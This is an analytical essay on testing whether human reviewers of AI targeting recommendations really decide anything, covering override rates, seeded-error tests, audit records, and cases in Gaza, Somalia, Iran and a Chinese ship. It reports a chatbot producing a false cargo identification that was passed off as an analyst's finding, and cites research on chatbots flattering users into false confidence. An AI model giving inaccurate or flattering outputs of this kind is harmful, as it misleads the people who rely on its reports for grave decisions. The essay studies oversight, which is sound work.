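Anyone with access can read a navy's corridors, defaults and stop orders, but it is harder to find out whether the officer who approves launches under those rules is deciding anything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that a bank's claim to have human approval should fail if its approval logs show reflexive acceptance. That standard is reasonable, but an auditor can't tell from a log whether reviewers approved by reflex or had good reason to agree with accurate software, so the auditor has to test the reviewers too. The work goes roughly in this order: identify the decision, ask what would have happened without the person, check a sample of approvals as well as refusals, measure how well reviewers tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and then inspect the records and the incentives.

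### Finding the decision

A decision that nobody signed may have settled the outcome. On the frigate, it may have been the choice of a display threshold. The auditor should therefore work backwards from the outcome and list every decision that would have changed it if made differently.

At each point, the auditor asks what would have happened if the person had done nothing. To test whether a required approval added anything, the auditor can randomly assign reviewers of old cases to see the evidence with or without the software's recommendation. Suppose reviewers approve 97% of targets when they see the recommendation and 70% when they don't. The recommendation then changed the decision in at least 27% of cases.

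That might be good if the software is usually right and the reviewers are not. The auditor still has to find out which recommendations were wrong and what the reviewers did with them.

### Why an override rate proves little

Most organisations can easily calculate an override rate, the share of machine recommendations that people reject or change. Suppose a headquarters' software recommends 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. Two reviewers each check the whole list and reject 20, so both have an override rate of 2%.

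| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 100) | 2 | 19 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 900) | 18 | 1 |
| Hit rate | 2% | 19% |
| False-rejection rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Errors that get through | 98 | 81 |
| Correct answers after review (of 1,000) | 884 | 918 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of right ones rejected. Reviewer A's two rates are equal, as expected from rejecting 20 targets at random. A also makes the list worse, since the software alone was right 900 times. Reviewer B is far better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, and a rejection from B has a likelihood ratio of about 170. But B still passes 81 of the 100 errors, so a commander can't rely on B to keep wrong targets off the list.

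An override rate mixes three quantities:

override rate = error rate × hit rate + (1 − error rate) × false-rejection rate.

Many combinations of correct and mistaken overrides produce the same override rate. But if the auditor knows how often the recommendations are wrong, the override rate puts an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers could have caught. When 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject 2%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. Officials in Catalonia's prisons disagreed with their risk program only 3.2% of the time. If the program was wrong about 10% of inmates, they corrected at most a third of its mistakes, but if it was wrong about 3%, they could have caught them all. A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are improving the decisions either. The participants in Zurich who changed 63% of a model's estimates made them slightly worse.

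The two rates also help to separate a reviewer's skill from their willingness to refuse. B almost never rejects a correct recommendation, which suggests that B notices many more problems than B acts on. Signal detection theory, the standard way of analysing such judgements, treats a reviewer's doubt as a score that tends to be higher for wrong recommendations, with the same bell-shaped spread for correct and wrong ones. On this model, if each reviewer rejected 5% of the correct recommendations, B would catch about 70% of the wrong ones and A would catch 5%. The figure for B is rough because it rests on a single false rejection, but the difference suggests different remedies. B may only need a commander who doesn't punish refusals, while A needs training or better evidence.

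### Checking the approvals

The 81 errors B missed are all among B's 980 approvals. An auditor who reads only the refusals will see none of them, and will conclude that the review works because B was right 19 times out of 20. A random sample of 100 approvals should contain about eight of the missed errors. If it contains eight, the true share of errors among the approvals could plausibly be from 3.5% to 15%, which puts B's hit rate between about 11% and 36%. That range is narrow enough to disprove a claim that B catches most errors, but too wide to show whether B has improved since last year. The auditor should also sample cases the software never showed to anyone.

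An auditor then has to establish which approvals were wrong. The auditor needs more time or better evidence than the reviewer had, and should not know what the software recommended or how the reviewer answered. Otherwise the audit may repeat the original mistake. After an air strike, the truth may be impossible to recover, and the auditor can then judge only whether the approval was reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

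An average can also hide the most serious mistakes. A reviewer might catch 90% of wrong grid references but miss every school wrongly listed as a target. Under the financial scheme, an agent that falls below a minimum standard on a critical point gets no profile, however good its average performance. A headquarters could similarly set a separate minimum hit rate for errors that would put many civilians at risk.

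### Seeded error tests

In a seeded error test, the tester mixes recommendations known to be wrong in with real ones, makes sure the wrong ones can't take effect, and counts how many the reviewer catches. The tester created the errors, so nobody has to work out the right answers afterwards. Airport security services do this when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

If a reviewer catches a share d of errors, the chance of missing all of n seeded errors is

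(1 − d)ⁿ.

A reviewer who catches 10% of seeded errors has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing all 30. If a reviewer catches none of the 30, their detection rate is therefore below about 10%, with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate after catching none of n errors is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 seeded errors, all missed.

Thirty errors are enough to detect a reviewer whose approval is only a token, but they give only a rough estimate of the catch rate for a reviewer who catches some. Someone who catches 15 of 30 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 31% to 69%. With 60 out of 120, the range is still 41% to 59%. Dividing 30 errors among ten reviewers gives a fair idea of the group's rate but almost no information about each member's, because a reviewer who misses all three of theirs could still have a true rate as high as 63%.

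The test also needs sound recommendations for comparison, because a reviewer who rejects half of everything will catch about half of the seeded errors. If a reviewer rejects 12 of 30 seeded errors and 11 of 30 sound recommendations of similar difficulty, the results are little evidence that the reviewer can tell the two apart.

The seeded errors should resemble real ones. A fuel depot with coordinates in the open sea is too easy to spot. An error that no available evidence contradicts is unfair to the reviewer, though it may expose a fault in the system. A useful set includes some errors that are visible on the screen and others that a phone call would reveal. Reviewers who catch the visible errors and miss the rest are reading the display without checking it against anything else.

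The tester also has to decide how often to seed errors. If real errors make up one recommendation in 100 and the tester raises this to one in ten, reviewers may become more suspicious than usual and catch more errors than they normally would. At a more realistic rate of one seeded error per 100 recommendations, the tester needs 3,000 recommendations to place 30 errors.

Seeded errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose a reviewer catches 6 of 30 seeded errors, or 20%, and also rejects 19 real errors. There were then probably about 95 real errors (19 / 0.2), of which about 76 passed. The uncertainty is large, since catching 6 of 30 is compatible with anything from about 50 to 250 real errors. The method also fails if the seeded errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

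### Seeding errors in live military work

Seeded tests are more dangerous in targeting than in airport screening, where a screener who misses a projected image of a gun lets through a harmless bag. If a targeting officer approves a seeded target and the test goes wrong, someone could be killed. The software has to block every seeded item from reaching a weapon, whatever the reviewer answers. Telling the reviewer afterwards that it was a test is not enough, because another crew may already have acted on the approval.

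Test data can leak into real operations. In November 1979 the American missile-warning system displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from an exercise scenario had got into its live computers. A seeded track on the frigate could spread over a data link to ships whose crews don't know about the test. A seeded target could stay in a database and later look like confirmation of a real report, or a learning system could train on the reviewer's approval of it. Every connected system therefore has to recognise the test marker, and the tester has to remove each item afterwards. Testers can reduce the danger further by placing seeded targets in empty desert instead of at the coordinates of a real house, although reviewers may find desert targets easier to reject.

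Tests also take time from real decisions. For an air-defence officer with 12 seconds to judge a missile, no test is worth the distraction. A navy should use a simulator, or replay recorded tracks on a separate console when the officer is off watch. Officers will know it is an exercise and probably try harder, so the navy should treat the share of seeded errors they catch as an upper limit on what they would catch under attack.

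Live testing is easier when a headquarters prepares its target lists days ahead. Even then, reviewing 30 seeded targets at 11.5 minutes each takes nearly six hours. The headquarters should add staff for this, because cutting the time spent on real targets would cause the failure that the test is meant to detect.

Reviewers who don't know about the test programme may feel tricked when they learn of it, and those who expect tests may dismiss a real attack as one. A fair compromise is to tell them that tests take place but not when, and to have someone outside their chain of command authorise each series of tests and stop it if necessary. Commanders should use the results mainly to fix the system. If a few missed errors can end a career, reviewers will refuse whenever they are unsure or warn each other about suspicious cases, and the tests will no longer measure their normal work.

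### Approval times, edits, reasons and second reviews

Between tests, an auditor has to rely on records of ordinary work. Approval time is mainly useful for showing that no review took place. If the evidence takes 20 seconds to open and the reviewer approves after three, the reviewer did not read it. A long approval time proves much less, because the reviewer may have left the window open while doing something else. Disabling the "approve" button for 30 seconds will lengthen approvals without ensuring that anyone reads the evidence. A quick answer can also be a good one if the officer investigated the contact while waiting for the software.

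A more informative test is whether reviewers spend longer on harder cases. Someone who takes 11 seconds over both an isolated bunker and a building beside a school is probably not weighing the difference. The trend over months also matters. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people using language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results. Users relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". An auditor who samples only the first weeks after a system arrives may therefore see more careful reviewing than happens later.

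An edit count is easy to fake, because a reviewer can rewrite half the words in a target description without changing the claim that the building is a headquarters. The auditor should count only the edits that changed the outcome or corrected a fact, and check whether those edits were improvements.

Written reasons are better evidence if they mention something that was not in the machine's output, such as the airport's reply. But reviewers under pressure will paste in a stock sentence, and a language model can now write a different and plausible reason for every case. One way to detect this is to give a colleague ten reasons and the ten cases they came from, with names and places removed, and ask them to match each reason to its case. If the colleague does no better than chance, the reasons were not about the cases. Reviewers should also give reasons for approvals, because a form that requires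 a page of explanation for a refusal but only one click for an approval encourages approval.

A second review adds little if the second person sees the first person's signature. Suppose a tester seeds 100 errors and each of two reviewers would catch 60% alone. After the first has caught 60, an independent colleague should catch 24 of the remaining 40. If the colleague catches only four, the second reviewer is mostly repeating the first one's decisions. High agreement between reviewers doesn't show that either is careful, because two people who each approve 98% of cases at random will agree 96% of the time.

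Incentives can explain patterns that these measures don't. The auditor can compare refusals on busy and quiet days, find out whether commanders set quotas, and ask what happened to the last few people who refused. If refusals halve whenever the queue doubles, but the software's error rate stays the same, reviewers are probably adjusting their standards to the workload.

### The Chinese ship

All these tests assume that the auditor knows which findings came from a machine. In September 2026 CNN reported a case in which commanders apparently did not know. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

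In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly drew on both public information and classified signals intelligence to work out what the ship was carrying. With further help from AI, the analyst wrote up the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and it went out to the military.

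Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

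People made every formal decision in this case. An analyst issued the report, and commanders sent up the aircraft. But those decisions depended on what the ship was carrying, and the chatbot's answer to that question reached commanders as an analyst's finding. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the answer look like a conventional intelligence product. A reader might have counted the signals intelligence, the public information and the analyst's assessment as three agreeing sources, when one chatbot had drawn the conclusion from all of them.

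The disguise could make commanders far too confident in the report. Suppose one ship in 1,000 on that route carries such components, an experienced analyst's own finding has a likelihood ratio of 500, and an unchecked chatbot's has a ratio of 10. Commanders who think the finding is the analyst's will put the chance that the report is true at 33%, while those who know it came from the chatbot will put it at 1%. A 33% chance might justify sending aircraft while someone checks the report, but a 1% chance would justify only the check.

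Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, finds the story believable. She told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources. Defense One mentions a related Princeton paper, which found that chatbots give users false confidence by flattering them.

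Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible but unproven because, as Keating acknowledges, outsiders don't know exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how officials discovered the error. Misreading the manifest would be a different mistake from pasting in the chatbot's answer. Accounts also differ on who found the error. According to The Jerusalem Post, a Special Operations Command analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, while Schuler describes such an analyst only as the chatbot's user.

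CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not say where the ship was going, and that US Central Command, which is responsible for forces in the region, did not immediately comment. All these articles rely on the same CNN report and its four sources, so their agreement does not independently confirm it.

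The officials who went back to the underlying intelligence exercised independent judgement, and it changed the outcome. But one known catch does not show how often such checks work. To estimate that, the Pentagon would have to sample AI-assisted reports that nobody questioned. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different tools and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output, so assembling that sample could be difficult.

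### The record to keep

A US Senate bill proposes some record-keeping, but a commander can start keeping records without it. The record should contain what the machine proposed, what the person saw and when, what each piece of evidence is based on, and who set the thresholds. The record for the frigate's contact might look like this:

| Seconds after detection | Entry | Origin | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
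| Before the watch | Threshold for "hostile" in this strait | Captain | Local traffic and intelligence |
| 0 | Object at 60 kilometres, descending | Ship's radar | Radar signal |
| 65 | "Business jet due on this route" | Airport controller, by radio | Flight plan |
| 75 | First opinion: probably civil | Officer | Airport's reply and radar |
| 80 | "Hostile", with advice to launch | Ship's software | Ship's radar |
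| 95 | "Hostile", in a signed message | Classifier, copied by an analyst ashore | Ship's radar |
| 140 | Refusal to launch | Officer | Airport's reply and radar |

The duplicate is easy to spot in the last column because both "hostile" entries are based on the ship's radar. The times show that the officer formed an opinion before seeing the software's label.

The ship should save the display as it appeared, because data in the system may never have reached the person who needed it, as happened with the aircraft's altitude on the *Vincennes*. The record should also list what the software ranked lower or left out, and identify the exact system. The financial scheme records the model and its version, the tools and credentials it could use, the accountable owner, and when that configuration was in force.

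*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes keeping a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from source data through inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects. Each stage has a minimum set of fields, and each handoff between software agents gets its own entry. The book also distinguishes information a system collected from information it inferred or generated. Such labels would have been useful on the report about the Chinese ship. The manifest data was collected, the identification of the cargo was inferred, and AI had helped to generate the report.

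The labels have to apply to individual claims. A general note that a report is "AI-assisted" will soon appear on nearly everything, and it doesn't distinguish a chatbot that corrected the spelling from one that identified the cargo. For each important claim, the report should name the person or system that reached it, link to the evidence and name anyone who checked the claim. The form should let an analyst who has checked nothing leave that last field blank. Otherwise, people will enter names even when nobody has checked the claim.

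People who expect an investigation may be tempted to alter the record. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes audit trails that are hard to change and a gate that blocks consequential actions outside limits people authorised beforehand. The proposal is conceptual, and Ahn reports no working version or test. A simpler precaution is to send a copy of each entry, as soon as it is made, to an office the unit does not control. A detailed log is also a security risk, since an enemy who obtained it would learn the ship's thresholds and what its crew tends to miss.

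An audit result holds only for the system the auditor tested. Under the financial scheme, a profile expires after a set period, and a new model, new tools or weaker controls can void it sooner. The scheme also grades the evidence. At the lowest level, an institution compiles its own evidence for its claims, as a navy does when it reports an override rate without having tested anyone. At the next level, the institution tests the system in its own environment, and at the highest, a qualified outside assessor runs the same tests.

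Outside testing needs staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office that has overseen the American military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

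## Reconstructing who decided in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Outsiders can't plant errors in a live target list, and they have no approval logs from the headquarters that chose targets in Gaza, Somalia and Iran. They have to work from leaks, casualty counts, satellite images and official statements. They can still ask an auditor's questions about each case: what the machine produced, what people checked, how long they had, and who decided how much error was acceptable. The evidence for Gaza is mainly testimony from anonymous officers, for Somalia it is a count of strikes and deaths, and for Iran it is a leaked inquiry into a single strike.

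### Gaza: 20 seconds a name

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, on an Israeli military system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to bomb.

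Keating repeats the magazine's finding that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender. One of Abraham's sources reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about 17 twelve-hour shifts.

The military reportedly began to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. If the full list had the same error rate, it contained about 3,700 people who were not militants, though the military did not attack everyone on it. If the sample was 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly be from 7% to 14%, or between 2,600 and 5,200 people. The staff may also have relied on some of the same intelligence as the software, which would make their check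 less reliable.

Confirming that the target is a man would do little to reduce this error. The mistakes Abraham's sources described included police officers, civil defence workers and men who shared a name with a militant, all of whom would pass this check. If a tenth of the wrong entries were women and the check caught all of them, the share of correct names would rise from 90% to 90.9%.

The Israeli military rejected this account, telling *The Guardian* that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

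The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database that cross-references sources can also rank people, and a rule requiring independent checks isn't evidence that officers carried them out. The remaining dispute is over what officers did. The military could largely settle it by publishing how long each approval took, what the officer had open on the screen, and how many names officers removed.

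Later reporting has pointed to the confidence level that commanders accepted, more than the software itself, as the main factor. This fits what one of Abraham's sources had already said, that the number of people Lavender marked kept changing depending on where the military set that level. The table uses invented figures for a population with 30,000 militants to show how much the level can matter when the software stays the same.

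| Score needed for a mark | Militants marked | Other people marked | Share of marks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 | 500 | 3% |
| Medium | 25,000 | 2,800 | 10% |
| Low | 28,000 | 9,000 | 24% |

Lowering the bar adds names that are wrong much more often than the list's average. Going from high to medium adds 12,300 names, of which 19% are wrong, and going from medium to low adds another 9,200, of which 67% are wrong. A commander who hears that the list is "90% accurate" can't tell from that how often the names near the bottom are wrong, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on every name checks those names no longer than the rest.

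If Abraham's sources are right, people made the important decisions before any officer looked at a name. People had already set the threshold and adopted the list, and commanders had reportedly allowed strikes on a single junior militant that they expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. These choices were about categories of people, and the later approvals of individual strikes were close to token. If the military's account is right, the analysts decided on each target individually, so it is true under both accounts that "a human decided".

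### Somalia: before and after Maven

Project Maven is the Pentagon's best-known programme for using AI in targeting. It began with computer vision, software that picks out people and vehicles in drone footage. It also produced the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the contractor Palantir that combines many sources of data on one display. Computer vision can mistake a farm truck for a military one, while the Smart System can pass on an old record that someone else got wrong.

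The computer vision software reached American special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, compared strikes before and after that date. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures below, citing the Intercept version. The exception is deaths per strike, which is calculated from those figures.

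| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

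Chance could explain part of the second change. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If every strike had carried the same risk throughout, a gap of that size would appear about a quarter of the time.

Other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed, and the new status loosened those rules. The administration also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that it is close to impossible to establish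 AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

The comparison should include the extra strikes, though, as well as the deaths per strike, because AI may have affected both. Finding more targets faster is one of Maven's purposes. If the software caused some of the extra strikes, it contributed to the deaths in them, even if each strike was no less careful than before. But looser rules would also have produced more strikes, and the totals can't separate the two effects.

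The counts are uncertain. A news report archived by News Sniffer cites a UN analysis of 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, which classed only 14 as "US supported" and attributed 42 of the 57 civilian casualties to Kenyan forces. Airwars attributes 64 strikes to the United States over nearly the same period. The Intercept (2020) reported that the American command for Africa had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations, while Airwars put the number of deaths as much as 6,800% higher. The before and after counts can still be compared if each source makes the same errors in both periods, but closer attention to Somalia after 2017 could have raised the later figures.

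To isolate the effect of the software, an analyst would need to compare strikes with and without Maven from the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Failing that, the analyst could look at a second country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven arrived later, and check whether deaths rose less there. The Pentagon could make the first comparison from its own files, but it keeps secret which strikes used the software. The public data are also getting worse. The Africa command carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

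The Somalia figures are evidence against the claim that AI made strikes safer, since a large improvement in accuracy should have appeared in them unless the looser rules hid it. Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced harm, but the figures don't show that AI killed more civilians either.

Manson's book gives some reason to doubt the early software. The first models were right less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

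None of these totals shows what any one person did with the software's output, but a strike in Syria comes closer. In October 2019 American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was on the compound. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, the people in the vehicle were three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed two of them and blew off the right arm of the third, a man named Barakat.

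The software correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander, or someone advising the commander, judged it to be a threat. This division of work followed the rule that sensors should prevail on measurements and people on what the measurements mean, but it still went wrong. One possible reason is that, in the middle of a raid, a detection by a targeting system already looks like a warning. If every vehicle on that road would have set off the same detection, the detection was no evidence that this one was hostile (a likelihood ratio of 1).

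There is no public information on how long the commander had or whether anyone looked for signs of civilian use. The American military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, so for seven years even a careful outside investigator would have recorded the strike as a purely human decision.

### Minab: a school listed as a military site

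On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. About 260 pupils were there, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The building had been inside the base until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Those dates come from Amnesty International's study of satellite images, as cited in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

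Trump at first suggested that Iran might be to blame. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that American military investigators had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused a mistaken strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. As of late September the military had not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

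A UN fact-finding mission reported that month that two cruise missiles had hit the school. It rejected the possibility that they had been meant for the neighbouring base (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*) and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

"The school was the target" and "the strike was a mistake" can both be true. The missiles hit where they were aimed, but American officials say the military had earlier mistakenly recorded the building as something other than a school. Neither account shows what the people who approved the strike knew about the building.

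The number of dead varies by source.

| Origin of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Early press report, 11 March | At least 175 |
| UN and Iranian officials, reported 24 March | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
| UN communication citing information received, July | At least 168 |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157, including 123 children |

The first figure comes from Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, and the second from Livingstone. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the last two and reports that the UN did not present the July figure as final. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) gives the mission's figure as "at least 156" instead of 157. The mission's 157 is the best single figure, because it is the latest and comes from an investigation.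 The earlier totals may include people whose deaths the mission couldn't confirm, or may reflect the confusion of the first weeks. All the sources report that most of the dead were children.

### Four things that went wrong

Bloomberg published the fullest account of the decision in September 2026, relying on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They described four problems: an outdated record, missing staff, haste and too much confidence in the Maven Smart System. Any of these problems could have contributed without the others.

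According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), satellite images showed walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings at the site years before the attack. Some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, but their observations never reached the military's main targeting database, which still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder describes the missed information as a note saying that one of the targets was a school, and reports that the move from the old database, MIDB, to a newer one, MARS, had fallen behind. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both databases, did not address them directly and pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts.

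As with the altitude on the *Vincennes*, somebody in the organisation had the right answer. Three of CNN's sources went further, saying that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that this directly contributed to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

A simple calculation shows why the age of a record should count. Suppose that one military site in 50 changes its use each year. The chance that a record is out of date after t years is then

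1 − 0.98ᵗ,

which is 2% after one year and 18% after ten. A planner could use this to send the oldest records back for checking first. If the list shows only "military facility", with no date beside it, a ten-year-old entry looks as good as one from last week.

Specialists in civilian harm, whose work includes looking for schools and hospitals near a target, did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. The signs were visible from above and the specialists would have been looking for them, so they were probably the best remaining chance of an independent judgement. Nobody can be sure that they would have caught the error.

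With Maven, staff drew up lists of proposed targets in minutes, work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds on the first day. Reviewers may have had longer than that for each target, because many people can review targets in parallel and may start days ahead. How long anyone spent on the school is unknown.

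However much time was available, the building was not what limited it. Unlike the Tornado that the Patriot crew took for a missile, it was not coming towards anyone, and the United States had chosen the day of the attack. The United States would have lost very little by leaving one doubtful site off the first day's list.

**Reliance on Maven.** The Smart System included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. This is the hardest of the four to check, because it depends on the judgement of anonymous people after the event and comes with no figure for how many recommendations the staff examined or rejected. People who took part in a failed process may also find it convenient to blame the software.

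Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the faulty intelligence did not necessarily come from AI, but that AI carried it into operational decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. Early reports that a chatbot such as Claude had chosen the target appear to be wrong. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, outdated data and the targeting process mattered more.

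An organisation can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and American officials blamed an outdated map and databases that still placed the embassy at its old address. AI changes how many outdated records an armed force can act on in a day.

The four problems also made one another worse. Suppose that a list of 1,000 targets contains ten wrongly recorded sites, and that three independent checks would each catch some of them: a refresh of old records catches 70%, civilian-harm specialists 60% and the final reviewer 50%. The number that gets through all three is

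10 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Without the first two checks, five of the ten get through, about eight times as many as before, even though the software and the final reviewer are just as good. If the final reviewer also relies on a recommendation based on the same old record, the reviewer catches almost none of the ten.

### "A human made the call"

On 23 October 2026 the retired general David Petraeus told a conference that AI had helped with the targeting at Minab but that he believed a person had made the final decision. In the spring, Cooper had said that American forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike, according to Particle News. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

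This is very likely true. Petraeus was giving his own assessment and did not claim to have seen the file, but Bloomberg's account matches his. EconoTimes notes that Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human process and did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Under the causal definition, people were in the loop.

The most serious critics don't dispute that, but they want to know whether the approval added anything. To find out, they would need to know who gave it, how long that person had to decide, what was on the screen, and whether it showed the age of the record. It would also help to know what happened to the other targets on the list. If reviewers removed 50 of the first day's recommended targets for good reasons, then a working check missed the school, but if they removed none, there may have been no working check.

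The Pentagon probably has most of these answers. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but had released nothing by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow wrote to the Defense Secretary to ask for a publication date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November (also covered in Common Dreams, 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*). On 23 October there was still no release date.

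Until the report comes out, the evidence is strong for some parts of the story and weak for others. Satellite images, which anyone can examine, support the account of the walls and the playground. The UN mission's finding about the missiles' target does not depend on American officials. The account of what happened inside the headquarters rests on leaks, and several news organisations may have spoken to the same few people. A Washington Post report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), based on more than a dozen interviews in the United States and Israel, also concluded that an intelligence error was the probable cause. That is useful support for the explanation that the record was outdated, but much weaker support for the claim that staff trusted Maven too much.

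### What the military changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Smart System. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added open-source information, such as public data on civilian activity near a target, and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These details come from The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's follow-up.

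Open-source information is the most promising of these because it does not come from the military database. According to The Decoder, targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps, so that a person could look at any mismatch.

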